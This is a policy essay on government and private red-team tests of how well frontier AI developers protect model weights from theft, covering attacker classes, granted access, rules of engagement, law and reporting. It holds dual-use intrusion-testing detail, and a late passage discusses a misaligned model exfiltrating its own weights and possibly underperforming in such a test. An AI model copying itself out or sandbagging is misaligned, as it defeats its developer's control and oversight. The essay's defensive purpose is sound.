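*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors with deep access to a company's records, systems and staff examine four kinds of risk, one of which includes model theft. The paper defines four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which the leading developers should reach soon, uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. The top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

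These assurance levels show how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusions, whereas RAND's security levels describe the attacker that a defence should stop. An auditor could therefore establish with great confidence that a developer's weights are badly protected. An auditor who only read documents and interviewed staff could also miss weaknesses that a mock attack would reveal.

Brundage and colleagues also answer Desai's question. They propose an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. They would limit conflicts of interest by making auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

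The proposals differ most in the power behind them:

| Proposal | Who would attack | Authority | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI (Mitch and colleagues) | NSA or CISA | New law | Repairs, then fines, publicity or suspension |
| Tests against tampering (Banerjee and Aarne) | Intelligence agencies and private specialists | Consent, later perhaps federal contracts or critical infrastructure status | None specified |
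| Quarterly exercises (Nevo) | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | None specified | Rapid repairs, with no stated penalty |
| SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues) | Nobody specified | Voluntary adoption | None |
| Private audits (Brundage and colleagues) | Auditors, who might hire a red team | Mainly contracts, insurance and other incentives | Possible loss of customers or cover |

### Burden, secrets and legal authority

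Mitch and colleagues accept that SAFE-AI would burden developers more than their other options. Strict rules could also favour large companies over small ones and help foreign competitors that face no such rules. In response, they propose reserving the hardest requirements for the largest training runs, which few small companies can afford. There are also few leading developers, so a regulator could adapt its oversight to each. Developers would pay nothing for the red team if the government extended to them the free service it already offers defence contractors.

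The developer would still have to pay for staff time and repairs. Repair costs are a weak argument against testing, because the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them. The risk of disruption is a better argument, since a clumsy test attack could interrupt an expensive training run or a service that customers depend on.

Nevo answers the worry about slowing down AI by proposing that the government develop strong defences now and leave open when anyone must use them. This is a good reply for research on secure chips, which would not interfere with a developer's work, but not for the quarterly attacks, which would take up its security staff's time from the start.

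Developers may also be reluctant to let a government team into their networks. The team could see trade secrets and customers' data, and the weaknesses it found could lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the two sides first agree on the scope of the test and on who may see the results. They could then start with a "purple team" exercise, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders. This would build trust and probably improve the defences. But it could not show whether the defenders would notice an intruder without help, and failure to notice intruders was one of the main problems CISA found in its tests.

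Developers already give CAISI models with the safeguards removed, so they will share sensitive material under the right terms. But it is harder to limit what a red team sees than what a model evaluation reveals, because nobody knows in advance which files the team will find. Developers' fear of regulation is also hard to remove. A voluntary programme could promise to keep its findings from regulators, but SAFE-AI could not, because the regulator needs the findings to do its job.

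Private auditors would avoid some of these problems. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company show its most sensitive information to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. However, private auditors usually lack the classified intelligence that some government red teams use to imitate foreign states, so they may be able to test defences against criminals but not against the most capable intelligence services.

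Legal authority is the biggest gap in most of the proposals. A government team generally needs either a company's permission or a law before it can break into the company's network. The June order does not grant that authority, and it explicitly creates no licensing system for AI models. Mitch and colleagues describe how the American electricity industry ran its own voluntary standards for years, though some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005, after the country's largest blackout. AI developers could follow the same path, but the theft of a model, unlike a blackout, cannot be reversed.

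A law can also lapse. CISA has been unable to enforce security rules at chemical plants that hold dangerous substances since its authority to do so expired in 2023. A law on testing AI developers would therefore be safer without an expiry date.

Federal contracts offer a quicker way to start, and Banerjee and Aarne would use them in the third year of their programme. Campus Technology similarly says that developers may feel obliged to join the classified review if they want government contracts or research money. But a developer could avoid a test its contract requires by giving up the contract, and one with serious weaknesses to hide would have the most reason to do so.

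## Specifying and staffing the attacker in a test of weight protection

A government that tests an AI developer, whether under a law or a contract, must say which attacker the developer has to stop. RAND's attacker classes are the obvious starting point, but the upper ones describe organisations far larger than any test team. The table gives figures for the three most relevant classes, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them, and adds a hypothetical red team of a size a government might realistically pay for.

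| | People | Time | Budget | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 10 experienced security professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Existing tools and servers for attacks; an insider also has real access |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
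| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |
| Invented red team | 20 | Four months | $2 million | Whatever the government or the developer grants it |

If "several months" means six and "years" means three, the red team's 80 person-months are a third more than an OC3 gang's 60. An OC4 operation has 1,200 person-months, 15 times as many as the red team, and an OC5 operation has 36,000, or 450 times as many.

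A bigger budget would not close the gap. RAND's $10 million for an OC4 operation comes to $100,000 per person for the year, which might not cover American salaries. A state needs little extra money for each operation because, as RAND explains, it has already paid for reusable tools. A regulator starting with $10 million would have to pay for those tools as well.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judge that companies can hire red teams to imitate OC3 and part of OC4, but that no commercial team can fully imitate OC5. They also point out that no general standard yet exists for tests at that level, so a company can underfund its testers, forbid the most useful attacks and still say it has had a red team exercise.

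A test "against OC4" can therefore show whether the remaining defences would hold if an OC4 attacker had already reached a given point, but it can't pit the developer against a real OC4 attacker.

### How a small team can stand in for a large one

A thief has to get into the developer's network, reach the weights and remove them. Suppose an OC4 attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting in within a year, the red team has a 10 per cent chance in four months, and either would have a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights once inside. The real risk of theft over the year would be 30 per cent, but the test would end in a theft only 5 per cent of the time. If the developer lets the red team in at the start, the test directly measures the red team's chance of stealing the weights once inside. The government still has to use intelligence and past attacks to estimate the real attacker's chance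 of getting in. The red team would probably also be weaker than a state once inside the network, so even this test may understate the danger.

In what security testers call an assumed breach, the red team starts with some access already granted. It might be given control of one ordinary laptop, to save the months it would otherwise spend trying to get in.

A working employee account can stand in for an insider whom a foreign service has bribed or threatened. RAND's classes are cumulative, so an OC4 attacker can do everything an OC3 attacker can, including what an insider can do, and an OC4 test should always include an insider. To simulate a zero-day, a trusted employee can run the red team's code on a chosen machine. Giving the red team network diagrams and source code can replace months of spying on the defences.

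Even for tests at SL3, RAND would give the team employee credentials and almost anything else that helped it test another part of the system. RAND lists 38 methods of attack and judges that eight are probably beyond OC3 but available to OC4 or OC5. A private team is most likely to need help with those eight. For OC5, Gekker and colleagues would add physical access to the developer's buildings and use intelligence about real adversaries to decide what the team receives.

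Granted access also suits the defences RAND wants developers to build. At SL4, a developer should have four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other three fail. Suppose each layer stops nine attempts in ten and failures are independent. An attacker would then get through all four once in 10,000 attempts. If one layer were useless, that would rise to once in 1,000, and a red team that had to beat all four would almost certainly fail in both cases. But if the developer let the team past the other three layers, it would quickly discover the useless one. RAND wants reviewers to test each layer separately and to count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security.

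The government also has to decide when to give the help. In European bank tests, the European Central Bank (ECB) allows this help, called a leg-up, only when the testers are stuck and have no reasonable alternative, for example because time is short. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the testers to report every leg-up. Banerjee and Aarne would instead start their tests against tampering by giving the attackers full access and knowledge of the defences. They would then take away some of these advantages in each later round, to find the weakest defence that still works.

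The European order seems better for a test of theft. It shows whether the outer defences work before anyone bypasses them, and a team that has seen the network diagrams cannot then attack as an outsider would. The reverse order would suit a developer that already expects the attackers to succeed and wants to know which defence to build first.

### An OC4 test, part by part

In a hypothetical test, a developer keeps its weights in a guarded data centre. A few trusted employees know about the test and give the red team help, but the security staff do not know about it. The red team tries to steal dummy weights, a harmless file the same size as the real ones.

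| What an OC4 attacker might do | In the test | How the test represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Trick employees by email or telephone | Live | The red team contacts real employees |
| Use known flaws and stolen passwords | Live | The red team attacks the developer's real systems |
| Enter an office and plug in a device | Live | Two testers try it at one office |
| Break in through a zero-day | Granted | A trusted employee runs the team's code on a server that staff use to log in from home |
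| Recruit a researcher | Granted | The team receives a researcher's account and laptop |
| Study the defences for months | Granted | The team receives diagrams and some of the code |
| Tamper with a supplier's software | Granted | A trusted employee installs a harmless program as if it had come with an update |
| Copy the weights out of the data centre | Live | The team tries to remove the dummy weights |
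| Bribe, blackmail or seduce an employee | Left out | The researcher's account stands in for the result |
| Read data from a machine's electronic emissions | Left out | Specialists measure the emissions separately |
| Break in with weapons | Left out | A separate exercise could test the guards |

The red team spends the first five weeks trying to get in without help. If it fails, it receives access to the login server in week six and the researcher's account in week ten. For the last four weeks, some of the team start inside the protected part of the data centre, as RAND recommends at SL4, and look for a way to send the file out.

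RAND suggests that the hardware protecting the weights should let out data equal to no more than perhaps 5 per cent of their size each year. At that rate, extracting a complete copy would take 20 years. The testers would therefore look for a way around the hardware, such as a forgotten backup or a second copy of the weights on a research server.

The team might fail to get in on its own but take the file undetected 11 days after receiving the researcher's account. The developer would learn that its defences against outsiders were reasonable but its defences against insiders were poor. A report saying only that the developer had "lost to OC4" would be less useful and slightly inaccurate.

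### What the test says about OC5

RAND's classes are cumulative, so a developer that loses this test for a realistic reason would almost certainly also lose to an OC5 attacker. Winning the test is much weaker evidence of how a developer would fare against one.

A test that grants the attackers control of a machine, without specifying how they got it, can cover even some methods that only a foreign intelligence service knows about. But the designers must have thought of what the method would achieve. For example, a test that grants control of a laptop would miss a new way to read the weights directly from the chips. RAND expects that unknown methods exist, and gives examples of techniques that states used for years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

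An attacker's patience is also hard to simulate. An OC5 attacker may have recruited a student who later joins the developer, or altered equipment before the developer bought it. Testers can give the red team a disloyal employee or a compromised component and see how much damage either could do, but this can't reveal whether the developer already has one. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without the government's help, and a four-month exercise couldn't settle that question.

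A government could still test parts of a defence meant for OC5. It might find, for example, that an isolated enclave held for four weeks against a team that controlled an administrator's machine. That would be good evidence about the enclave, but the government should report only that result and not certify the developer as secure against OC5. Gekker and colleagues warn that a weaker test could give developers a false sense of security.

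### Is granted access cheating?

If a developer lets the red team in and then loses, it can object that no real attacker would have got that far. Two recent CISA tests show why this objection is sometimes fair. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that CISA's red teams took full control of both organisations' networks. One organisation never noticed. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the other's security staff isolated the affected machines within minutes, and the test then continued from an assumed breach.

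The headline is true of both organisations, but the second can reasonably say that it stopped the attack and that the team got further only because someone let it back in. That excuses its outer defences but not its inner ones, which should have limited what the team could do next. The public can judge the result properly only if the tester says exactly when the team received help.

The company mnemonic, which carries out tests under the European framework, faced the same objection. Its *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* describes a case in which the testers could not get into a web server. They were given information about some of the server's files but still could not get in, so they asked the organisation to install a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on the server. mnemonic defends the request on the grounds that attackers of the same calibre had installed web shells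 in real incidents. It adds that the purpose was to help the organisation learn rather than to show off the testers' skill.

The argument about learning will not persuade a developer that faces a penalty or bad publicity if it loses. The argument about real incidents is stronger. The ECB (2025) expects bank tests to imitate attackers whom intelligence identifies as a genuine threat, and a regulator could similarly cite a past case or a piece of intelligence to justify every advantage it grants the attacker. RAND has already collected many suitable cases. Attackers once infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security software company, so a state could plausibly take over an AI researcher's phone.

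As in the nuclear exercises, the regulator should settle these arguments before the attack. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) lists the leg-up process among the things to consider when drafting the attack plan. If the intelligence is secret, a few of the developer's employees who hold security clearances could check it.

A developer could still object that the advantages are realistic individually but not together. If an attacker had an even chance of obtaining each of four advantages, and the chances were independent, it would obtain all four only about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). This objection is reasonable against a test meant to show how a theft would probably happen, but weak against a test of a single layer, because such a test has to remove the other layers to work. The regulator should tell the developer which kind of test it is running.

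### Who should attack

Four kinds of organisation could supply the red team. The entries for national laboratories and a regulator's own team are more speculative than the others because neither has a public record of running this kind of test on AI developers.

| | Capability | Independence | Security clearance | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Highest, including spying and physical entry | High, unless it is a customer or opponent of the developer | Yes | May want to keep the flaws it finds |
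| National laboratory | Probably strong on hardware, less certain on long intrusions | High, unless it works with the developer | Many staff | May depend on joint projects |
| Cleared private firm | Good for OC3 and part of OC4 | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Some staff | May want more work from developers |
| Standing regulator team | Depends on recruitment | High | Yes, if the government arranges it | Staff may hope for jobs at developers |

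Intelligence agencies are the strongest candidates to play the attacker in terms of capability. Few people have worked on OC5 operations, and most of them did so for a government. Gekker and colleagues expect government teams with access to intelligence to give better assessments than commercial teams.

An intelligence agency that plays the attacker may not want to tell the developer how it got in, because it also collects zero-days for spying on other countries. Suppose its team enters through a zero-day in a common program, meaning a flaw the program's maker doesn't know about. If the agency reports the flaw, the maker will fix it and the agency can no longer use it abroad. If the agency doesn't report it, the developer stays exposed to any other state that has found the same flaw. The agency also has a reason to hold back its best methods during the test, because each use of a zero-day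 risks revealing it.

The agency could agree to use only flaws that it will report, and ask the developer to grant it the access that its other flaws would provide. The developer would learn what happens after such a break-in, and the agency would keep those flaws secret. The NSA's team in the Eligible Receiver exercise also succeeded without secret tools. However, the developer would not learn about a real hole in its outer defences, so this compromise favours the agency.

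An agency may also be in a dispute with the developer, such as over how the government may use the developer's models. The red team might come across the developer's legal advice or negotiating plans, and the developer might suspect that the agency chose the date or target to pressure it. Even an honest result would then be hard to trust. The regulator should be able to use a different team in such a case, and should forbid the testers from passing what they find to officials involved in the dispute.

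The findings also need protection from everyone else, because an account of how to steal a developer's weights would be nearly as valuable to a foreign state as a way into the developer's network. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

National laboratories avoid some of these conflicts because they mostly do research and have less reason to keep flaws secret. They might be especially useful for examining chips and secure rooms. A laboratory that uses a developer's models or works with the developer on research should declare that tie.

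Private firms are the easiest to hire, and their testers may know AI systems better than an agency's do, but they have a conflict of interest because developers are also their customers. Irregular, a security company, sells red teaming to AI developers and governments, and several of its staff co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the paper's recommendations, which include detailed specifications for elite red teams, and that RAND told the peer reviewers to look for bias. One of Irregular's founders also helped write RAND's attacker classes. These ties don't make the advice wrong, and few people know enough to give it, but a regulator shouldn't let one company help define the attacker, play that role in the test and then sell the repairs.

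Nuclear regulators had a similar problem when the industry supplied the attackers. A government testing AI developers could avoid most of it by choosing and paying the attacking firm itself and charging the developers a fee. It could also change firms regularly and exclude any firm that had recently advised the developer, both of which Gekker and colleagues suggest for security audits.

A standing team at the regulator would be the most independent and could compare one developer with another. CISA already has such a team for federal agencies, and it measures how long an intruder can stay in a network unnoticed. But a team of 20 that spent four months on each developer could test only three a year and would have no time left for planning or training. It would also have to compete with AI developers for staff, and a later government could cut it, as happened to other testing programmes in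 2025.

The best arrangement is probably to split the work among three bodies. A small permanent team at the regulator would choose the attacker, decide what help to grant and watch the exercise. A private firm would carry out most of the attack, and an intelligence agency would check that the attack was realistic and lend specialists for the hardest parts. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) divides the work similarly, but the bank under test hires the attackers, whereas here the regulator should hire them.

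### AI agents on the attacking side

RAND defined its attackers in 2024 by headcount. Hackers now use AI agents in real attacks, so headcount is no longer an adequate measure of how much work an attacker can do. If each member of a ten-person gang could direct agents that do the work of nine more people, the gang would do 600 person-months of work in six months, half as much as an OC4 operation. It would still lack trained spies, legal cover and intercepted communications.

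A red team can use agents too. With the same help, 20 testers would do 800 person-months of work in four months, two-thirds of RAND's original figure for OC4. Agents make the test cheaper to run, but a foreign state would also have them, and if they helped it equally, it would still have 15 times as much labour as the red team.

The specification should therefore define which models and how much computing power the attackers may use, as well as how many people they have. For an outside attacker, a sensible minimum is the best model that anyone can buy or download on the day the test starts. A red team restricted to older models would resemble the mock attackers of the 1990s, who lacked some of the weapons they were allowed under the official threat.

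This raises a problem because the strongest models belong to the companies being tested. If the red team uses the target's own model through an ordinary account, the developer may notice the attack in its logs, and the model may refuse to help. If the team uses a rival's model, the rival's logs may contain a record of the target's weaknesses. Running the agents on government-controlled computers would be safer. Developers already give CAISI models with reduced safeguards for evaluation, but using one to attack its maker, or another company, would need a new agreement.

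Developers also have unreleased models. An outside attacker would not normally have these, so giving them to the red team for the whole test would exaggerate the threat. But a researcher who can use an unreleased model at work could also use it to plan an insider theft, so the red team's borrowed account should include whatever agents that researcher normally has.

Those agents can be a weakness even if nobody uses them to write attack code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's files might show employees information they are not allowed to see. A red team should try asking the assistant for restricted information before trying to break into the server. Gekker and colleagues likewise want elite teams to check whether the company's internal AI tools could speed up an attack, which requires testers who understand both AI systems and ordinary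 networks.

A misaligned or compromised model might also try to copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat, although their first draft includes no defences designed specifically for it. Many of the defences against foreign states should help, since a limit on outgoing data works the same way whoever is sending it. But an agent that already has permission to run code near the weights starts much closer to them than most human thieves.

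A government could test this by telling the developer's own strongest agent to get the dummy weights out, using only the permissions it has in its normal work. RAND recommends a simpler version at SL4, in which ordinary software inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. An agent could look for routes that the software's author had not thought of, so the test would need strict safety limits. If the agent succeeded, the developer would have found a serious weakness, even if the agent was only following instructions. A failure would be only weak evidence that a model really trying to escape would fail, because the agent might not have tried its hardest.

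## Rules for attacking live AI infrastructure

Guards in nuclear force-on-force exercises use lasers because live ammunition would be too dangerous. A red team at an AI developer has less to simulate, since it can actually log in to a server and copy a file. However, the file it steals, and sometimes the computers it attacks, need harmless substitutes.

### Three possible targets

A test could use the real weights, dummy weights that the developer stores and guards in the same way, or a replica of the whole system.

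| Target | What makes it realistic | What it leaves out | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real weights | Real network, staff and files, including copies people have forgotten | Nothing | A real leak, a spoiled training run, exposed customer data |
| Dummy weights | Real network and staff | Everyday use of the weights | A spoiled training run, exposed customer data |
| Replica | The same equipment and settings | Staff habits, forgotten copies and old mistakes | Little, if nothing connects it to the real network |

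Taking the real weights would be the most convincing test, but it would also cause the loss the regulator wants to prevent. The red team's computers, which are probably less well guarded than the developer's, would hold a complete copy.

It is safer to let the red team read only a tiny part of the real weights. The control team, the few employees who manage the test, picks a random position in the file, and the red team reports the few bytes it finds there. Those bytes are useless to a thief, but they show that the team could have read the rest. The red team then tries to get the dummy out, which tests whether the developer notices or blocks a transfer of that size. The two steps cover most of what a thief would have to do.

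Keeping a dummy in storage leaves one theft route untested. While a model serves customers, its weights are also in the memory of many chips, and a thief who controls one of the machines running the model may be able to copy them from there. To test this route, the developer could run an open-weight model on a few ordinary machines and send it made-up requests. Nobody would lose anything if the red team stole that model, because anyone can already download it.

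Even when the red team's target is a set of dummy weights, its attack can damage the systems around them. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work in step, so a scan that overloads one storage server could halt it. If 50,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a six-hour halt would waste $600,000. Damage that doesn't halt the run would be worse, because the developer might train for weeks before noticing it. The red team could also see customers' conversations. The rules should forbid the red team to change anything on machines that are training a model, and should let it open only the conversations of invented customers.

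Trade secrets are harder to keep from testers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that research ideas can leak through a glimpse of a screen. A tester hunting for passwords will also read many internal documents. Gekker and colleagues suggest security-cleared testers, tiers of disclosure and strict rules for handling data, but they do not want trade secrets to limit what testers may examine, especially in high-risk systems. This seems right, because a developer could otherwise exclude documents that a thief would use to find the weights.

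A replica avoids nearly all these dangers. Banerjee and Aarne would use one for their tests against tampering, though they are not confident that it is realistic enough. A replica would often not be realistic enough for tests of theft. CISA's team got through a federal agency's network with a file of passwords that a former employee had left behind, and nobody would think to put such a file in a replica. A replica of an isolated enclave would be more faithful, because the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows only a minimum of tested and signed software inside. A regulator should therefore run the main test on the real network with dummy weights, and use a few replica racks for attacks that might break something.

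### When the defenders can recognise the dummy

Security researchers set up honeypots, decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, so any contact with one is evidence of an intruder. *InferD* (2026) applies the idea to the servers that run AI models. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a version for the models themselves. A developer adds a little code to a model file, leaves the file where staff are unlikely to look, and gets an alert when someone loads it.

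Dummy weights can become a honeypot by accident. Suppose the developer's systems read the real weights 10,000 times a day, and one reading in 1,000 sets off a false alarm. The security staff get ten of these a day and may learn to ignore them. Nothing normally reads the dummy weights, so the staff would notice the first alarm about them. The developer would then catch the red team but could still miss someone stealing the real weights.

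The control team can make the dummy less conspicuous by giving the file an ordinary name, planting it months early and encrypting it like real weights, so that its contents look no different. Scheduled programs can then load it, back it up and move it around as if researchers were using it. But an engineer may still wonder why the file belongs to no project.

Swapping the real weights for a dummy late in the exercise would avoid most of this problem. The red team would look for the real weights and prove it had reached them by reading the few bytes. A trusted employee would then put a dummy in the same place for the team to take. The defenders would have no time to learn about the dummy, although the swap itself may set off an alarm.

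The regulator should also check whether any alarm that catches the team protects the real weights or only the dummy. If it protects the real weights, the developer should get credit for the detection. Otherwise, the team should continue as though nobody had noticed. Developers should remain free to plant their own decoys, since a real thief would encounter those too. NVIDIA's type of decoy would catch only some thieves, because it works only if the file format can run code and the thief loads the file on a machine connected to the internet.

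### Who knows, and how to spot a real intruder

The test can surprise the defenders only if few people know about it. DoD (2024), which sets rules for the US military's red teams, calls these people trusted agents. They sign non-disclosure agreements and may not reveal without permission when an attack starts or ends, what it targets or which internet addresses it comes from. If each person had a 3 per cent chance of leaking something, the chance of a leak would be 14 per cent for a group of five (1 − 0.97⁵) and 46 per cent for a group of 20.

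An AI developer would need an executive who can stop the test, a lawyer, an engineer who can plant the dummy, and someone senior in security who can prevent an overreaction. GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* similarly requires approval from at least one leader of the incident response team. Someone in that role has an interest in the result, so a regulator should not tell them the planned route of attack.

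AI developers attract real spies, and one could easily be in the network during a test that lasts for months. Defenders who suspect a test may not take a real intrusion seriously. But if any employee could ask the red team whether it was responsible, nobody would practise responding to an attack. GitLab's *How the Red Team Operates* therefore tells testers to neither confirm nor deny their involvement, and to refer the employee to the normal reporting procedure. Security directors can ask through a private channel. The red team then pauses its secret work until it has a definite answer, and if the intruder is someone else, the director can extend the pause.

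Telling the red team apart from a real intruder depends on good records. GitLab's testers log what they did, when, and from which address. A regulator should keep a live copy of such a log, so that someone outside the developer can compare it with the evidence of an attack at any hour. The log needs this much detail because a real intruder might be on the same server that the red team is attacking that day.

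If the activity does belong to the red team, the person who asked now knows about the test. GitLab may continue in secret with that person's help, continue openly or stop. It may also give up only the machines that the defenders found, which both sides then treat as "virtually contained". This option seems best for an exercise that simulates theft, because detection sets the attackers back, as it would in reality, but the exercise can still test the other defences.

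After a test, DoD requires the organisation to destroy any list of the red team's addresses and digital signatures. Defenders could otherwise use the list to recognise the next test.

### When to stop

In the US Department of Energy's mock attacks, anyone who sees a serious danger calls an "exercise freeze". According to *Rule of Engagement*, a handbook for these exercises, the senior controller relays the call over every radio network and all the players stop where they are. A computer test needs a similar rule, but software keeps running after its operator stops typing, so every attack tool should have an off switch and an expiry date.

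The red team should freeze if:

- anyone finds signs of a real intruder
- a training run or customer service starts to fail
- the team has copied more of the real weights than the agreed few bytes
- the team finds real customers' data in an unexpected place
- someone is in physical danger.

The red team must also know when to report a flaw before the test ends. GitLab lets its testers keep quiet about many flaws, to give the defenders a fair chance of noticing an attack. But they must report a flaw immediately if it is publicly exposed, outsiders could realistically exploit it, and an attack would disrupt the business or expose sensitive data. An AI developer should adopt a similar rule, since it would be reckless to leave such a flaw open for the rest of a four-month test.

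### Staff and buildings

Gekker and colleagues want the rules to state clearly that testers may deceive employees, install malware, use real or simulated informants and test physical security. GitLab is more cautious. Its testers may send deceptive messages to work accounts, but they do not telephone staff, approach them on social networks or target their home networks. They attack a work laptop only if its user has volunteered it.

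A reasonable compromise would allow testers any deception through an employee's work account, telephone or laptop, and forbid threats, bribes, romance and contact with families. Real spies would ignore these limits, but employees are civilians, and a government should not blackmail them for a test. Testing only volunteers would distort the result, because people who offer their laptops are probably more careful than other employees. The developer could instead tell everyone it hires that testers may attack work equipment.

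It should also promise not to punish anyone the testers fool. GitLab leaves the names of fooled employees out of its final report and offers to meet them afterwards to reassure them. This is kind and also good for security, because people who fear punishment may hide a real mistake.

Breaking into a building is riskier than breaking into a network, because guards may be armed. Testers should stay away from power and cooling equipment, and carry a telephone number that someone answers at any hour and a signed letter authorizing the test. The letter must come from someone with the authority to approve the test. In 2019 police in Iowa arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but the building belonged to the county. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

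### Systems that belong to someone else

The same problem arises with computers, because AI developers rent many of theirs. A developer can agree to an attack on its own systems but not on everything they depend on:

| Owner | What the developer can usually allow | What needs the owner's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Attacks on the developer's own accounts and rented machines, within the provider's rules | Attacks on shared equipment or the provider's staff |
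| Data centre operator | Attacks over the network on the developer's own servers | Entering the building, testing its guards |
| Supplier | Tests of a product that the developer has installed | Attacks on the supplier's network or its software updates |

Owners have good reasons to refuse to let their systems be attacked. An attack on shared equipment could harm other customers, and some cloud providers compete with the AI developers they serve. But leaving these systems out can invalidate the test, because a thief could reach a developer through a supplier, just as CISA's team got from one federal agency into another through a connection between them.

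A regulator could require developers to keep their most valuable weights only with providers that accept tests. Developers would then ask for consent before signing a contract, while the provider still wants their business. Telling one trusted agent at the provider about a test beforehand should be enough. If the provider's whole security team knew, nobody would learn whether it could detect the attack.

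### Consent and legal power

Under US law, a test that attacks computer systems is a crime unless the tester has permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. States have their own laws on computer crime and trespass, and federal wiretap law restricts the interception of messages. A contract with the developer can give the tester permission, but only for the developer's own systems and the methods it has accepted, and the developer can end the test by withdrawing its consent. A tester who uses a stolen password to enter a supplier's network may lose the contract's protection without realising it.

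The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. This exemption is of limited use to a regulator because the work must already be lawful on other grounds. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is neither kind of agency, and a private firm working for it would be even more exposed legally.

The Fourth Amendment is another obstacle, because the government generally needs consent or a warrant to search a business. Courts make exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but an AI industry that has never needed licences probably would not qualify at first.

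The NRC has a much simpler position. Congress told it to test plants, and nobody may run one without its licence, so a company that refuses the tests risks losing the right to operate. AI developers need no licence, so Congress would have to create the power to test them. A law such as the one Mitch and colleagues propose for SAFE-AI should at least:

- authorise named agencies, and firms working for them, to attack the developers it covers
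- extend to companies that store those developers' weights
- protect testers who follow the rules from prosecution and lawsuits
- require a warrant or a similar independent check if a company objects
- settle who pays for accidental damage
- limit what the government may do with anything else the testers find.

Even with this power, the regulator should work out the details of the test with the developer, because a red team that knows which servers are fragile will break fewer of them. The power would matter most when a developer refused a test or tried to exclude its weakest system.

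### A report worth stealing

A successful red team ends up with written instructions for stealing the weights, which stay dangerous until the developer closes the route.

The NRC has dealt with a similar danger for decades. Its public report to Congress gives the number of failed exercises but leaves the scenarios in non-public documents. Many details of plant security are Safeguards Information, a protected but unclassified category. People can see them without a security clearance if they need them for their work and pass a background check, so the staff who must fix a weakness can find out what it is.

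| Form | Who can use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Classified report | People with clearances who need it | Many of the developer's engineers cannot read it |
| Anonymised lessons | Other developers | Readers may guess whose weakness it was |
| Public summary | Everyone | It may point thieves to an easy target |

Banerjee and Aarne propose classification for their tests. This suits any secret intelligence the red team used, but it could hinder repairs, because clearances require US citizenship, as Mitch and colleagues point out, and AI research relies heavily on people born abroad. An equivalent of Safeguards Information would work better for the repairs, though Congress would probably have to create it.

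Lessons from the tests are hard to anonymise because there are so few developers. Many people in the industry would recognise "a company that designs its own chips". The regulator could wait to publish a weakness until several tests had found it. The NSA and CISA did something similar in October 2023, when they published common problems that their teams had found across many large organisations.

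Mitch and colleagues also propose an annual public report on compliance that names no developer. The NRC's count of failures reveals little about any one plant because it covers many. But if a regulator tested only three AI developers in a year and announced that two had failed, a thief would have a good idea which developers to target. The regulator could instead publish a total for several years, and only after checking that the weaknesses had been fixed. The public would have to wait, but would still see whether developers were improving.

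The regulator should store the report as carefully as it labels it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up research secrets so that few people know all of them, and a regulator can divide up the report in the same way. The engineers who repair a login server need to know what is wrong with that server but not how the thief would continue from there. The complete version can stay on one computer with no network connection, and the testers should wipe their own machines after delivering it. The plan of attack needs the same care before the test. At Y-12 in 2012, one email without a secrecy warning spoiled a written test of the guards' security knowledge.

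## What should count as passing a test of weight protection

The regulator has to decide beforehand what counts as the developer failing, because many tests will end somewhere between a clear failure, where the red team steals the dummy weights, and a clear pass, where it never gets past a login page.

### What a thief needs

At a nuclear plant, attackers win by disabling everything in a target set. For a model developer, a target set is everything a thief needs to run a stolen model, which is either a readable copy of the weights or an encrypted copy and its key. If the developer encrypts every copy, the file and the key form a target set, like the two pumps and the valve at the invented plant. But if a researcher has left an unencrypted backup on a server, that backup is a target set by itself. Developers should list their target sets in advance, as nuclear licensees do, and red teams should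 look for any that are missing.

When the NRC defines a target set, it does not count on operators to save the reactor by some extraordinary action. A regulator of AI developers should likewise not count on police to seize the thief's server before anyone copies the stolen weights again.

The rules against theft at the fuel facilities in Virginia and Tennessee are a closer model for AI because they specify an amount. The NRC requires these sites to protect against the theft of a "formula quantity" of weapons-usable material, such as five kilograms of uranium-235 or two kilograms of plutonium. A test of weight protection also needs a threshold, because attackers can steal weights a little at a time.

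### Four definitions of loss

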